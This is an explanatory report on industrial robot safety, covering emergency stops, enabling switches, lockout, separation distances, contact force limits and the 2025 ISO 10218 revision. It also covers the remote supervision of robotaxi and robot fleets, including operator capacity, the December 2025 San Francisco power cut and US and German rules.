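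An emergency stop normally halts the whole installation. If the installation is very large, the designer may give each section its own stop buttons, but then signs must show which section each button covers, and workers need training in what it does. DGUV also warns about the boundaries between sections. For example, a conveyor that keeps feeding parts into a stopped robot may be dangerous, so the stop may have to cover both.

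### Teaching a robot from inside the fence

Programmers often have to stand near the arm to teach it exact positions. They carry a teach pendant, a portable control with its own emergency stop, and switch the robot to a manual mode that limits its speed to 250 millimetres per second. If a programmer takes half a second to notice a wrong movement and react, the arm moves 12.5 centimetres at that speed, compared with 75 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second. DGUV considers 250 millimetres per second generally slow enough that the main hazard is a bump, but recommends a lower speed where the arm could crush or shear a hand.

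Programmers easily send the arm the wrong way. In its technical manual, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes that a worker facing a robot may tell it to move left and see it move right, because the robot's left is the worker's right. OSHA identifies overfamiliarity as the most common problem, which leads people who know a robot well to put themselves in dangerous positions.

The programmer's main protection is the enabling device, a hand-held switch that lets the robot move only while the person holds it in its middle position. Either letting go or squeezing harder stops the arm. IDEC, which makes these switches, explains in *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* that a startled person may reflexively do either and that nobody can predict which. The American robot standard, quoted in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*, notes that tests have shown both reactions. Older two-position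 switches stop the arm only on release, so the arm keeps moving if a frightened programmer clenches the switch.

An enable switch must not re-enable the robot when a clenched hand relaxes and passes back through the middle position. The switch described in *Enable Switch*, a page from Epson's robot manual, prevents this by skipping the enabling position on the way back.

Holding the enabling switch in its middle position must not start the arm by itself. The programmer also has to press and hold a movement key. But DGUV points out that this key does not have to meet the same safety requirements as the enabling switch. Programmers need to know that if the key develops a fault, squeezing the enabling switch alone may set the arm moving.

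An enabling device protects only the person holding it, and only if that person notices the danger in time. A second worker inside the fence needs a second device, so DGUV asks manufacturers to provide a connection for additional enabling devices.

Some robots let a worker take over by moving the arm directly, which is called hand guiding. In OSHA's example, the worker steers the arm to a heavy box, then steers the box onto a truck while the robot bears the weight. The arm moves only while the worker holds down a control. Hand guiding avoids confusing left and right, but it keeps the worker within reach of the arm, so the designer still has to limit the arm's speed and look for places where it could trap a hand.

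### Lockout before entry, and a separate restart

Before entering a cell for repairs, a worker should normally lock out its energy by switching off the power at an isolating switch and fastening the switch with a personal padlock, so that nobody else can turn it back on. Compressed air, springs and raised parts also store energy, so the worker has to release or secure them. An emergency stop does not replace the lock, because a colleague can release the button without knowing that anyone is inside.

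Two of the accidents in OSHA's manual are the kind that lockout prevents. In one, a worker accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. In the other, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal the program had been waiting for, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker, although nobody had pressed a start button.

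Resetting an emergency stop must not by itself restart the robot. Whoever resets the button no longer wants that stop, but the robot may still be unsafe to move. The operator should check that it can move safely and then press a separate start control from a place with a full view of the cell.

A robot in monitored standstill, a category 2 protective stop, may restart without anyone pressing a button if the sensors show that nobody remains in the protected space. This saves time where people often walk past. The sensors have to cover the whole space, including the area behind machines. A beam across the entrance is not enough, because it clears once the person has stepped inside.

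### How far away the robot must stop

A robot without a fence can slow down or stop as people approach, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. The designer has to find the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before contact, assuming the person keeps walking towards it.

The person walks while the system reacts and while the robot brakes. The robot moves at its current speed during the reaction time, then covers its stopping distance. Sensor error and the reach of an outstretched arm call for further allowances. Adding these gives

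S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time, t_s the stopping time, d_s the robot's travel while braking and C the allowances. For example:

| Part of the distance | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 m/s for 0.1 s of reaction and 0.3 s of stopping | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 1 m/s for 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
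| Robot's travel while braking | Measured or supplied by the maker | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | Sensor error and reach | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.14 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 26 cm, because both the person and the robot keep moving. A person who runs at 3 m/s needs 1.7 metres, so a designer who expects people to hurry through the area should not base the distance on walking speed.

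If the robot slows down early, people can pass closer without stopping production. Suppose that at 0.25 m/s the robot can stop in 0.1 seconds within 2 cm. The required distance then falls to about 0.57 metres, but the robot must finish slowing before the person gets that close. If it brakes evenly from 1 m/s, the person and robot together close about 0.76 metres during the reaction and the slowdown, so the slow zone has to begin at about 1.33 metres. If the zone began at 1.14 metres, the robot would not slow down in time and would have to stop.

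These distances depend on the load and the arm's position, and they change as the brakes wear. OSHA advises employers to recheck the stopping performance and the safety distances after installation. It also suggests comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from the safety settings, to detect changes to those settings.

### When the robot may touch someone

In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person if the contact stays within limits meant to avoid pain. The designer has to distinguish transient contact, where the person's body can move away after the impact, from quasi-static contact, where the robot traps a body part against something, so the force can last.

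ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016, gives limits for each part of the body. For the chest it allows about 140 newtons in quasi-static contact and twice that in transient contact. A simple model estimates the peak force of an impact by treating the body as a spring:

peak force = speed × √(stiffness × effective mass)

The effective mass combines the moving mass of the robot with that of the body part. If a robot with 10 kg of moving mass hits a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the combined effective mass is (10 × 40) / (10 + 40) = 8 kg. At 1 m/s the peak force would be about 447 newtons, well over the limit of 280. At 0.6 m/s it would be about 268. A designer can use this calculation to choose a starting speed, but then has to measure the contact on the real machine. The model does not apply to a trapped hand, because the motors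 can keep pushing after the impact.

Pressure needs a separate limit because a small edge concentrates the force. A push of 140 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives 14 newtons per square centimetre. On an edge of half a square centimetre, the same push gives 280. Rounded corners and padding therefore lower the pressure even if the force stays the same.

OSHA recommends listing the possible contacts, including those that occur when a worker leans towards the arm, and measuring the force and pressure of each one. Designers should prevent any contact with the face, temples or throat. The limits also cover the tool and the workpiece, so a gentle arm carrying a sharp metal sheet may still need a fence. Many installations combine the two methods, so the robot moves fast while nobody is near and, when someone approaches, slows to a speed at which contact would be acceptable.

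### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. ISO (2025) published the new edition of Part 2 in February 2025. The new editions of both parts replace versions from 2011.

According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, Part 1 now contains the requirements for robots in collaborative applications that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. It also adds requirements for operating modes and for cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. For example, an attacker who changes a robot's speed limit over the network can invalidate every distance calculated from it.

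The new edition divides robots into two classes. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) explains that the class depends on the manipulator's mass, maximum force and maximum speed. Class I robots are expected to pose less danger, while Class II, which includes most industrial robots, has stricter requirements. Part 2 also has new clauses on normal stops and on having a single point of control, which prevents someone at a desk from starting a robot while a colleague beside it is using the pendant.

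The term "collaborative application" has replaced "collaborative robot", as ANSI reports, because the robot is only one part of what a worker might touch. An arm that is safe with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a blade. The United States adopted the revised requirements on 29 October 2025 and added a separate part for companies that use robots.

Part 2 of the standard does not cover the hazards of mobility when a manufacturer mounts an arm on a mobile platform, and it excludes places open to the public. The manufacturer of such a robot therefore has to combine several standards and check for hazards created by using the arm and base together, such as the arm swinging out while the base turns.

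### How overrides fail in use

Layne (2023) found 41 robot-related deaths in the US from 1992 to 2017. About 83% involved stationary robots, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. The study searched death records by keyword, so it may have missed cases. It also couldn't estimate the risk per hour, because nobody recorded how long people worked near robots. Older studies from Sweden and Japan, cited in OSHA's manual, also found that many accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing, setup and repair.

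Clearing a fault can be deadly if the robot restarts while people are inside its station. On 18 June 2016, production stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea and three colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted abruptly and fatally crushed her. That December, the US Department of Labor said its investigators had found failures to use energy-control procedures and to provide safety locks. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout rule.

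Locking out the power supply would have kept the robot still, whatever had caused the restart. But workers are tempted to skip lockout when it takes ten minutes and the fault takes 20 seconds to clear, especially while a production line is waiting. OSHA lists pressure to resume work as a source of accidents. Fixing a sensor that fails every hour, or moving it outside the fence, may therefore protect workers better than more lockout training.

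Stop functions can also give people a reason to defeat them. On some installations, unplugging a teach pendant breaks the emergency-stop circuit and halts every robot on the line. Designers add a bypass so that workers can move the pendant to another station, but a bypass button can stick, or someone can wedge it down. DGUV recommends a timer that ends the bypass after a few minutes. The red button on an unplugged pendant no longer stops anything, so DGUV wants the pendant stored where nobody will reach for it in an emergency.

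Wireless controls make it harder to know which machine will stop. If two identical robots work side by side, an operator could pick up the wrong pendant and stop the other robot while the dangerous one keeps moving. Matching numbers on the robot and the pendant help, but people under stress may not read them. A light on the robot that turns on when someone picks up its pendant would show which robot the pendant controls before anyone needs to use it. The robot should also stop if it loses the pendant's signal, provided that stopping is safe.

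A company that makes safety switches, quoted in Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, notes that people may be unable to approach a moving robot to press its stop button in an emergency. It also warns that someone who restarts a machine from a distance may not see a person in a blind spot. Its product uses wireless signals, cameras and other sensors to trigger a stop, then requires a manual reset at the machine. The company has an interest in selling the product, but requiring a reset at the machine makes sense with any maker's equipment because it brings someone close enough to look for people.

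A barrier that keeps people away from a robot can also trap someone who is already inside. OSHA training slides describe a robot that completed an automatic cycle and pinned a worker against a guardrail. The designer must therefore leave room between the barrier and the arm's full range of movement, including the movement of the back of the arm.

### Robots that fall or drop their load

Cutting the power makes a fixed arm safer, but a robot on two legs may fall. If a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. It could strike anyone within 1.7 metres, or further away if its arms were stretched out, so someone at the safe distance from the earlier example, 1.14 metres, would be well within range. The designer of such a robot needs to set a safe distance that covers a fall, or give the robot a way to stop without losing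 balance.

ISO is developing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, described it to ZDNet Korea in February 2026. The standard will cover industrial mobile robots that need continuous control to stay upright, including robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels. The committee chose this definition because experts could not agree on what counts as a humanoid. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and the committee aims to publish the standard in about May 2028. Franklin called this schedule fast for a standard, so it could slip.

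Until then, manufacturers have little settled guidance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the research concerned physical safety, including how robots can tolerate faults and falls. Jason Fiorillo, chief legal officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, says in Foley Hoag's *Conversations With The Industry* (2026) that the "big red button" has limits once robots move around with less direct supervision.

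*Beyond the Collision*, a supplier's article in Machine Design, proposes that humanoids slow down, change route or pause instead of always making a full emergency stop. This would prevent many unnecessary falls. Humanoids would still need an emergency stop, because the software that chooses the gentler response may have failed.

Stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own, as Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety*. A designer can prepare for this by defining exit states, the conditions in which a robot may safely end each part of a task. The exit also depends on why the robot has to stop. The robot has time to finish in an orderly way if a supervisor withdraws permission for a safe action, but not if a person is in the arm's path.

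For example:

| Task in progress | Poor exit | Better exit |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper holds a heavy part | Cut all power and drop it | Keep the grip closed with a spring, hold the arm still, then lower the part |
| Humanoid walks with a box | Cut power in mid-step | Finish the step, put the box down, crouch, then cut power |
| Arm welds a seam | Freeze with the torch on | Switch off the torch and move it clear |
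| Mobile robot crosses a fire exit | Stop in the doorway | Clear the doorway, then stop |

The better ways to stop a robot all take time, so it may also need a faster fallback for immediate danger. The designer has to decide which hazard is worse. If a humanoid robot's arm is about to crush someone, freezing the arm while the legs keep balancing may be safer than continuing or cutting all power.

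Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random points in the task and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing matters because a robot that stops well between steps may not stop well in the middle of one. The test should also measure how long the command takes to reach the motors.

### Limiting what a learned controller can do

Robots increasingly use neural networks to decide how to move. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* explains why this is difficult for safety engineers, who usually assume that a robot follows a programmed path with a predictable worst case. A robot that has learned a task may perform it differently each time. Tests can show that the robot usually behaves well, but they cannot cover every situation.

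Engineers faced a simpler version of this problem with ordinary robots. DGUV notes that the production program normally doesn't meet the requirements for safety functions, so an independent, two-channel system has to supervise it. The same arrangement can limit a learned controller. The network generates a movement, and a small safety program with fixed rules checks its speed, position and distance from people. If the movement breaks a rule, the safety program slows or stops the robot. Engineers can examine and certify the safety program without explaining the network.

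The separation formula can serve as one of the rules. Suppose the robot brakes at a constant rate that takes it from 1 m/s to rest in 0.3 seconds, and the other assumptions stay as before. With a person 1 metre away, the layer lets the robot move at up to 0.9 m/s. At 0.6 metres it allows just under 0.4 m/s, and at 0.36 metres or less the robot must stand still. The network can choose any movement within these limits.

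In IO+'s *Beyond the chatbot* (2026), Shankar Sastry, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, advocates a similar combination, in which provable control methods set the boundaries and learned control works inside them. The guarantee depends on the sensors and the rules. If the safety sensors miss a person lying on the floor, the safety layer will allow full speed. A rule about speed won't stop a robot from handing someone the wrong chemical. On a legged robot, the safety layer can't block all fast leg movements, because the robot may need them to avoid falling.

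### Supervising mobile machinery under EU law

The EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. According to Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World*, the regulation addresses risks from software and machine-learning components that perform safety functions. An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep learned software out of the safety layer.

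Annex III of the regulation sets duties for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor or a robot that carries goods round a factory. It calls the person in charge a supervisor and requires a supervisory function, through which that person receives information from a distance and gives a few commands:

- The supervisor may stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and state. The function must not allow other commands.
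- These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and its protective devices are working.
- The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The machine must alert the supervisor to present or imminent danger that requires intervention.
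- The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The second duty covers restarting from a blind spot, so a supervisor who sees only a moving dot on a map could not lawfully restart the machine. The last duty requires a lost connection to lead to a safe state, which for a balancing robot again means more than cutting the power.

A correction in July 2023 moved the regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed further amendments on digital documents and common technical specifications, but none on the supervisory function. The EU has also been revising its AI legislation, so manufacturers should check the current consolidated text before they certify a machine.

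The duty to alert the supervisor helps only with dangers the machine detects. Annex III also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, so an employer has to work out whether a supervisor busy with one robot can respond to another in time.

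## Supervise many vehicles or robots from a control room

An employer has to decide how many machines each remote supervisor will look after, and that number depends first on the kind of work the supervisor does. One person may be able to watch a whole fleet of warehouse robots, but someone who steers a car from a desk can handle only that car.

### Monitoring, assistance and remote driving

| | Continuous monitoring | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
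|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Status and video from every machine, all the time | One vehicle's cameras and its question, once it asks | Live video from one vehicle, all the time |
| What the person commands | A stop, a pause or a new task, on their own initiative | An answer, an approval or a suggested path | Steering, braking and speed |
| What a lost connection does | Nobody watches for problems the machine has missed | The vehicle gets no answer and waits or pulls over | The vehicle has no driver and must stop by itself |

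People who monitor machines have to notice trouble without a prompt, which they do badly for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Remote assistance avoids this problem by having the vehicle request help. But if a robotaxi's software misinterprets a scene with full confidence, the vehicle sends no request, and no remote operator is watching it.

Remote driving makes the heaviest demands on the connection. If the connection drops at 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 14 metres every second with nobody steering, so it needs to be able to stop safely on its own.

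### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven developers of automated vehicles how their remote staff work. All seven, including the lorry developer Aurora (2026), said that the vehicle normally does all the driving, but they differ in what staff can do with a stuck vehicle.

In its letter, Tesla describes direct control as a last resort. Staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). This is remote driving, though slow and rare. Waymo told Markey that it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car from a fast lane onto the hard shoulder, at 2 mph and with the wheels at a fixed angle. In February 2026 Waymo said that nobody had used the tool outside training.

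The delays in the table come from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Each is the time a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | The most that remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100 to 140 ms, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | 300 ms to the desk, 80 ms back |
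| Nuro | Give limited advice | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 16 km/h | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Move a stopped car at 3 km/h | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles, which is the figure an outsider would most need to judge the staffing. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles, but said that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide "at any given time". Waymo (2026) adds that the 70 include the team that handles collisions and other emergencies. The total workforce must be several times larger, since filling 70 positions around the clock with people who work 40 hours a week takes about 294 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

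Waymo has about 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants on duty at any time, or 43 vehicles per assistant, though some of the vehicles are parked or charging. The assistants work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet makes about 400,000 trips a week, which works out to 1.8 minutes of staff time per trip. The average trip must receive less help than that because assistants spend part of their time waiting for requests, so they can't be steering the cars throughout their journeys. These figures don't show how many trips would have failed without an assistant's help.

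### How many machines can one person handle?

In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with it.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

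Suppose a robot needs one minute of help and then works alone for ten. During those ten minutes the operator can help ten other robots, which makes 11 in total.

This assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time a machine spends waiting. It may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another machine, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't realised that it needs attention. Both waits lengthen the interaction:

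fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing + delay from lost awareness) + 1

If the robot in the example waits half a minute in the queue and another minute and a half before the operator notices and understands its problem, one operator can supervise 10 / 3 + 1, or about four robots, instead of 11. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations of unmanned aircraft, including such waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67%, and the operator's loss of awareness was the largest cause of the drop.

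Having vehicles request help removes much of the delay in noticing problems, but assistants can still fall behind. If 70 assistants serve 3,000 vehicles and sessions last one minute on average, the assistants can handle 70 requests a minute, or one from each vehicle about every 43 minutes. The one-minute average is an assumption; Waymo says a typical session lasts only seconds. At that rate of requests, the assistants have no spare time, so the queue grows when requests happen to bunch together. The table uses a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random and any assistant can answer any of them.

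| Requests per minute | Share of capacity used | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 50% | Practically none |
| 60 | 86% | 1 second |
| 69 | 99% | About 50 seconds |
| 300 | 429% | Keeps growing |

In the last row, every vehicle in the fleet sends one request within ten minutes. By the end of that time, the assistants have answered 700 requests and 2,300 vehicles are still waiting. Clearing the queue takes another 33 minutes even if no vehicle sends another request, and the average wait is about 16 minutes.

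Sharing requests among all the assistants greatly shortens the wait. If each assistant looked after a fixed group of 43 vehicles, at 86% of capacity a vehicle would wait nearly three minutes on average instead of one second, because some assistants would have a queue while others had nothing to do. Waymo uses a common pool, but it passes each request only to an assistant certified for that kind of task. If few assistants are certified for a task, the pool for those requests is much smaller than 70.

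To set the number of machines per person, a designer should measure request rates and session lengths for each type of request and leave spare capacity for random peaks. The designer then has to look for events that would make many vehicles need help at once, because no affordable number of staff could cover them. A company can also adjust its fleet to the staff available. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and can call in more staff, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service.

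### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car also asked an assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline:

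- From noon, some signals were dark, and the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to call cars back because its own depots had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number and answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up the work of parking or recalling the cars.

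Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. This count includes stops caused by congestion and other factors as well as dark signals. In more than 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest, up to 64 cars.

The stops also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a Waymo car blocked its way, and another car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, so suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets. The surge also slowed the hotline for emergency crews,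 according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

Average demand was too low to explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute session and all of them had happened before 5:55 p.m., assistants would have received about 20 requests a minute, well below the capacity of 70 assistants. Requests must have bunched together, sessions must have run long, or too few of the people on duty could answer this kind of question. Waymo didn't give the number of requests or assistants in either of its accounts.

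Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the driving software. The timeline supports his view, since the lights had been out for about five hours before the queue grew, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service.

Each confirmation request was sensible on its own, but the control room received the same question hundreds of times or more when one answer would have covered the whole area. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that the company's product manager told a city hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance"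 at dark traffic lights. Marking a region removes the queue of requests, but one mistaken entry can affect hundreds of cars at once. A second person should check the marked area before the fleet uses it.

Some of the stalled robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each car gets help separately. A remote assistant who takes requests from a pool sees one car and has no reason to know that it is blocking three others. A control room therefore needs someone with a map of the whole fleet and the authority to decide which car moves first.

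### Delay and narrow views

The picture on a remote screen is always slightly old. The table shows how far a vehicle travels during the delay.

| Delay | At 16 km/h | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 0.7 m | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
| 250 ms | 1.1 m | 3.5 m | 6.9 m |
| 500 ms | 2.2 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |

Remote driving adds a delay while the video travels to the driver and another while the command travels back to the car. If each delay is 250 ms and the driver needs one second to react, a car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres before it begins to brake, compared with 14 metres for a driver in the car. At 16 km/h the delays add only about 2 metres, which is a good reason for a speed limit like Tesla's. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous.

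No research or federal standard has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Markey's office criticises Waymo for using assistants in the Philippines, whose connection is 100 ms slower than that of its American staff. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time, but an assistant advising a waiting car takes several seconds to answer anyway. If the answer takes five seconds, another vehicle approaching at 50 km/h moves 69 metres in the meantime. The assistant's thinking time therefore matters far more here than the network delay, and the car has to check the scene again before it acts on the advice. In one example from Waymo's letter, an assistant suggested a path and the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter it.

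Cameras also show less than a person at the scene would see. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip 11.5 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres. Someone standing 5 metres ahead of the camera and 4 metres to the side is outside the picture. More cameras fill the gaps, but the assistant then has to work out how the images fit together.

### When the assistant gives a wrong answer

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office disputes this, citing an NTSB investigation. The office says a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. American drivers must normally stop for such a bus because children may be crossing.

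A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect an obstacle in the way. It is much less able to reject wrong guidance that it requested because its software was uncertain. The promise that a car will ignore dangerous advice is therefore most reliable for preventing collisions with visible objects and least reliable for applying traffic rules or interpreting a scene, which are often the tasks for which the car requests help.

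Markey's office also asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an old picture, but it offered no evidence for either explanation. A simpler explanation, also unproven, is that the assistant saw less than a driver would have. A driver following a bus sees its warning lights come on and sees it slow down, while an assistant joins after the bus has stopped, when its sign may be edge-on or hidden behind another vehicle.

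Remote staff are only part of Waymo's difficulty with school buses. By November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and the company recalled its software the next month. The district's count doesn't separate software errors from those by remote staff.

Showing the assistant a replay of the last ten seconds before asking a question can make wrong answers less likely. The question should be about one visible fact, such as whether the stop sign is out, and the choices should include "can't tell", in which case the car stays where it is. For the few questions where a mistake could kill someone, two assistants could answer separately. If each were wrong once in 1,000 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in a million. The real gain would be smaller, because the same poor image can mislead both.

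### What supervisors notice on their screens

Two studies from 2026 look at people who monitor machines continuously. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues had 18 people watch a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching hazard, or both, and rated their awareness and workload. They watched only one machine at a time, so the study doesn't show how many a person can monitor at once.

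| | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 |

(The paper's text gives 23.7 for the car with screens and vest, apparently repeating the figure for the vest alone.) Hazards could also approach the drone from above or below, and watching it took more effort and left people feeling less aware. The vest improved the ratings without significantly changing the workload.

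Participants who had only the vest sat in front of blank screens, yet they rated their awareness higher than people who could see the scene. The ratings may therefore partly reflect how clear the signal was rather than how much people knew. Wang and colleagues did not use the accuracy of participants' hazard reports as an outcome. The simulation also gave the vest the location of every hazard, which real sensors can't always provide. The results justify testing vibration as a way to direct a supervisor's attention, but vibration can't replace a view of the scene.

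The second study, *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), tracked the eyes of 12 novices as they watched eight minutes of recorded video from two indoor robots, with three camera views of each. The work is meant to help fleets such as hospital delivery robots, but none of the participants supervised such robots as a job. They shifted their gaze to the other robot more often than chance would predict when it was handling something or carrying out a definite action, and less often when it was driving or idle.

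Operators in a control room could overlook a stuck robot because it looks much like an idle one, so the display should mark any robot that has stopped for longer than its task requires. Zhou and colleagues also want designers to adapt robots' behaviour to each operator's habits, but the evidence for this is still thin. People who watched the same type of scene agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention, with scores of 0.54 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Across all scenes the score was only 0.24. But each person saw a different pair of clips and had to talk aloud, so the differences between people may not reflect lasting habits. The participants also had no failures to catch, so the study could not test whether they were looking in the right place.

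### Automated trucks in a mine

Mining companies in Western Australia supervise driverless haul trucks from control rooms, some of them more than 1,000 km from the pit. The job is easier than supervising robotaxis because the company controls the whole site. It maps every road, decides who may enter, and fits the manned vehicles with equipment that reports their position to the trucks. A truck can also usually stop where it is, and the company loses only production.

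The remaining danger comes largely from people who share the roads without knowing what the control room has planned. In August 2014 a driverless truck at one of these mines turned across the path of a manned water cart, and the two collided. The state's mining department found that the cart's driver did not know the truck's intended path, although the cart had a display meant to show it. The department also criticised how the mine managed changes to the roads in the control system. When a controller assigns a truck a new route, the system should send the change to the other drivers and confirm that they have noticed it before the truck uses the route.

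### Shifts and training

Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night, for three or four days at a time. May Mobility's assistants spend just under seven hours at the desk, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work and half an hour for lunch. Tesla's work actively for about 7.5 hours. None of the companies published data on errors by hour of shift, so their letters don't show whether the longer shifts are less safe. Night work and long quiet periods are good reasons for caution, and a company could easily check for a problem by comparing how often assistants give wrong answers early and late in a shift.

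Training at Motional takes about 60 days and includes classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and supervised work. Waymo's assistants must pass a test for each type of request, and they retrain every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must complete more training before returning to live work. This keeps people with a known weakness away from the cars, though it may also discourage assistants from reporting errors nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to punish staff who report fatigue or safety concerns.

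Waymo measures whether its assistants answer correctly and how long they take. But an assistant under pressure to be quick may answer before understanding the scene. Managers can reduce this pressure by judging speed only on routine requests.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo says it teaches them the rules of the road where its cars drive and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. Markey's office considers using overseas assistants an unnecessary risk that no other company takes. A test on American signs, school buses and police signals would address the concern more directly than a licence requirement, since people can pass a driving test without judging such scenes on a screen.

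### The rules in force

Germany has separate rules for remote driving and remote assistance. An ordinance in force since 1 December 2025 allows people to drive cars from a control station with nobody on board, for an initial five years and only in areas approved by the authorities. The person at the control station has the duties of a driver. For vehicles that drive themselves, a 2021 law requires a technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it constantly.

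The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, so no national rule limits the delay, the length of shifts or the number of vehicles per person. California requires companies to train their remote operators, and Zoox says its programme meets the requirements. Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026 with a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Cummings, who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, had said after the power cut that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote operations (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

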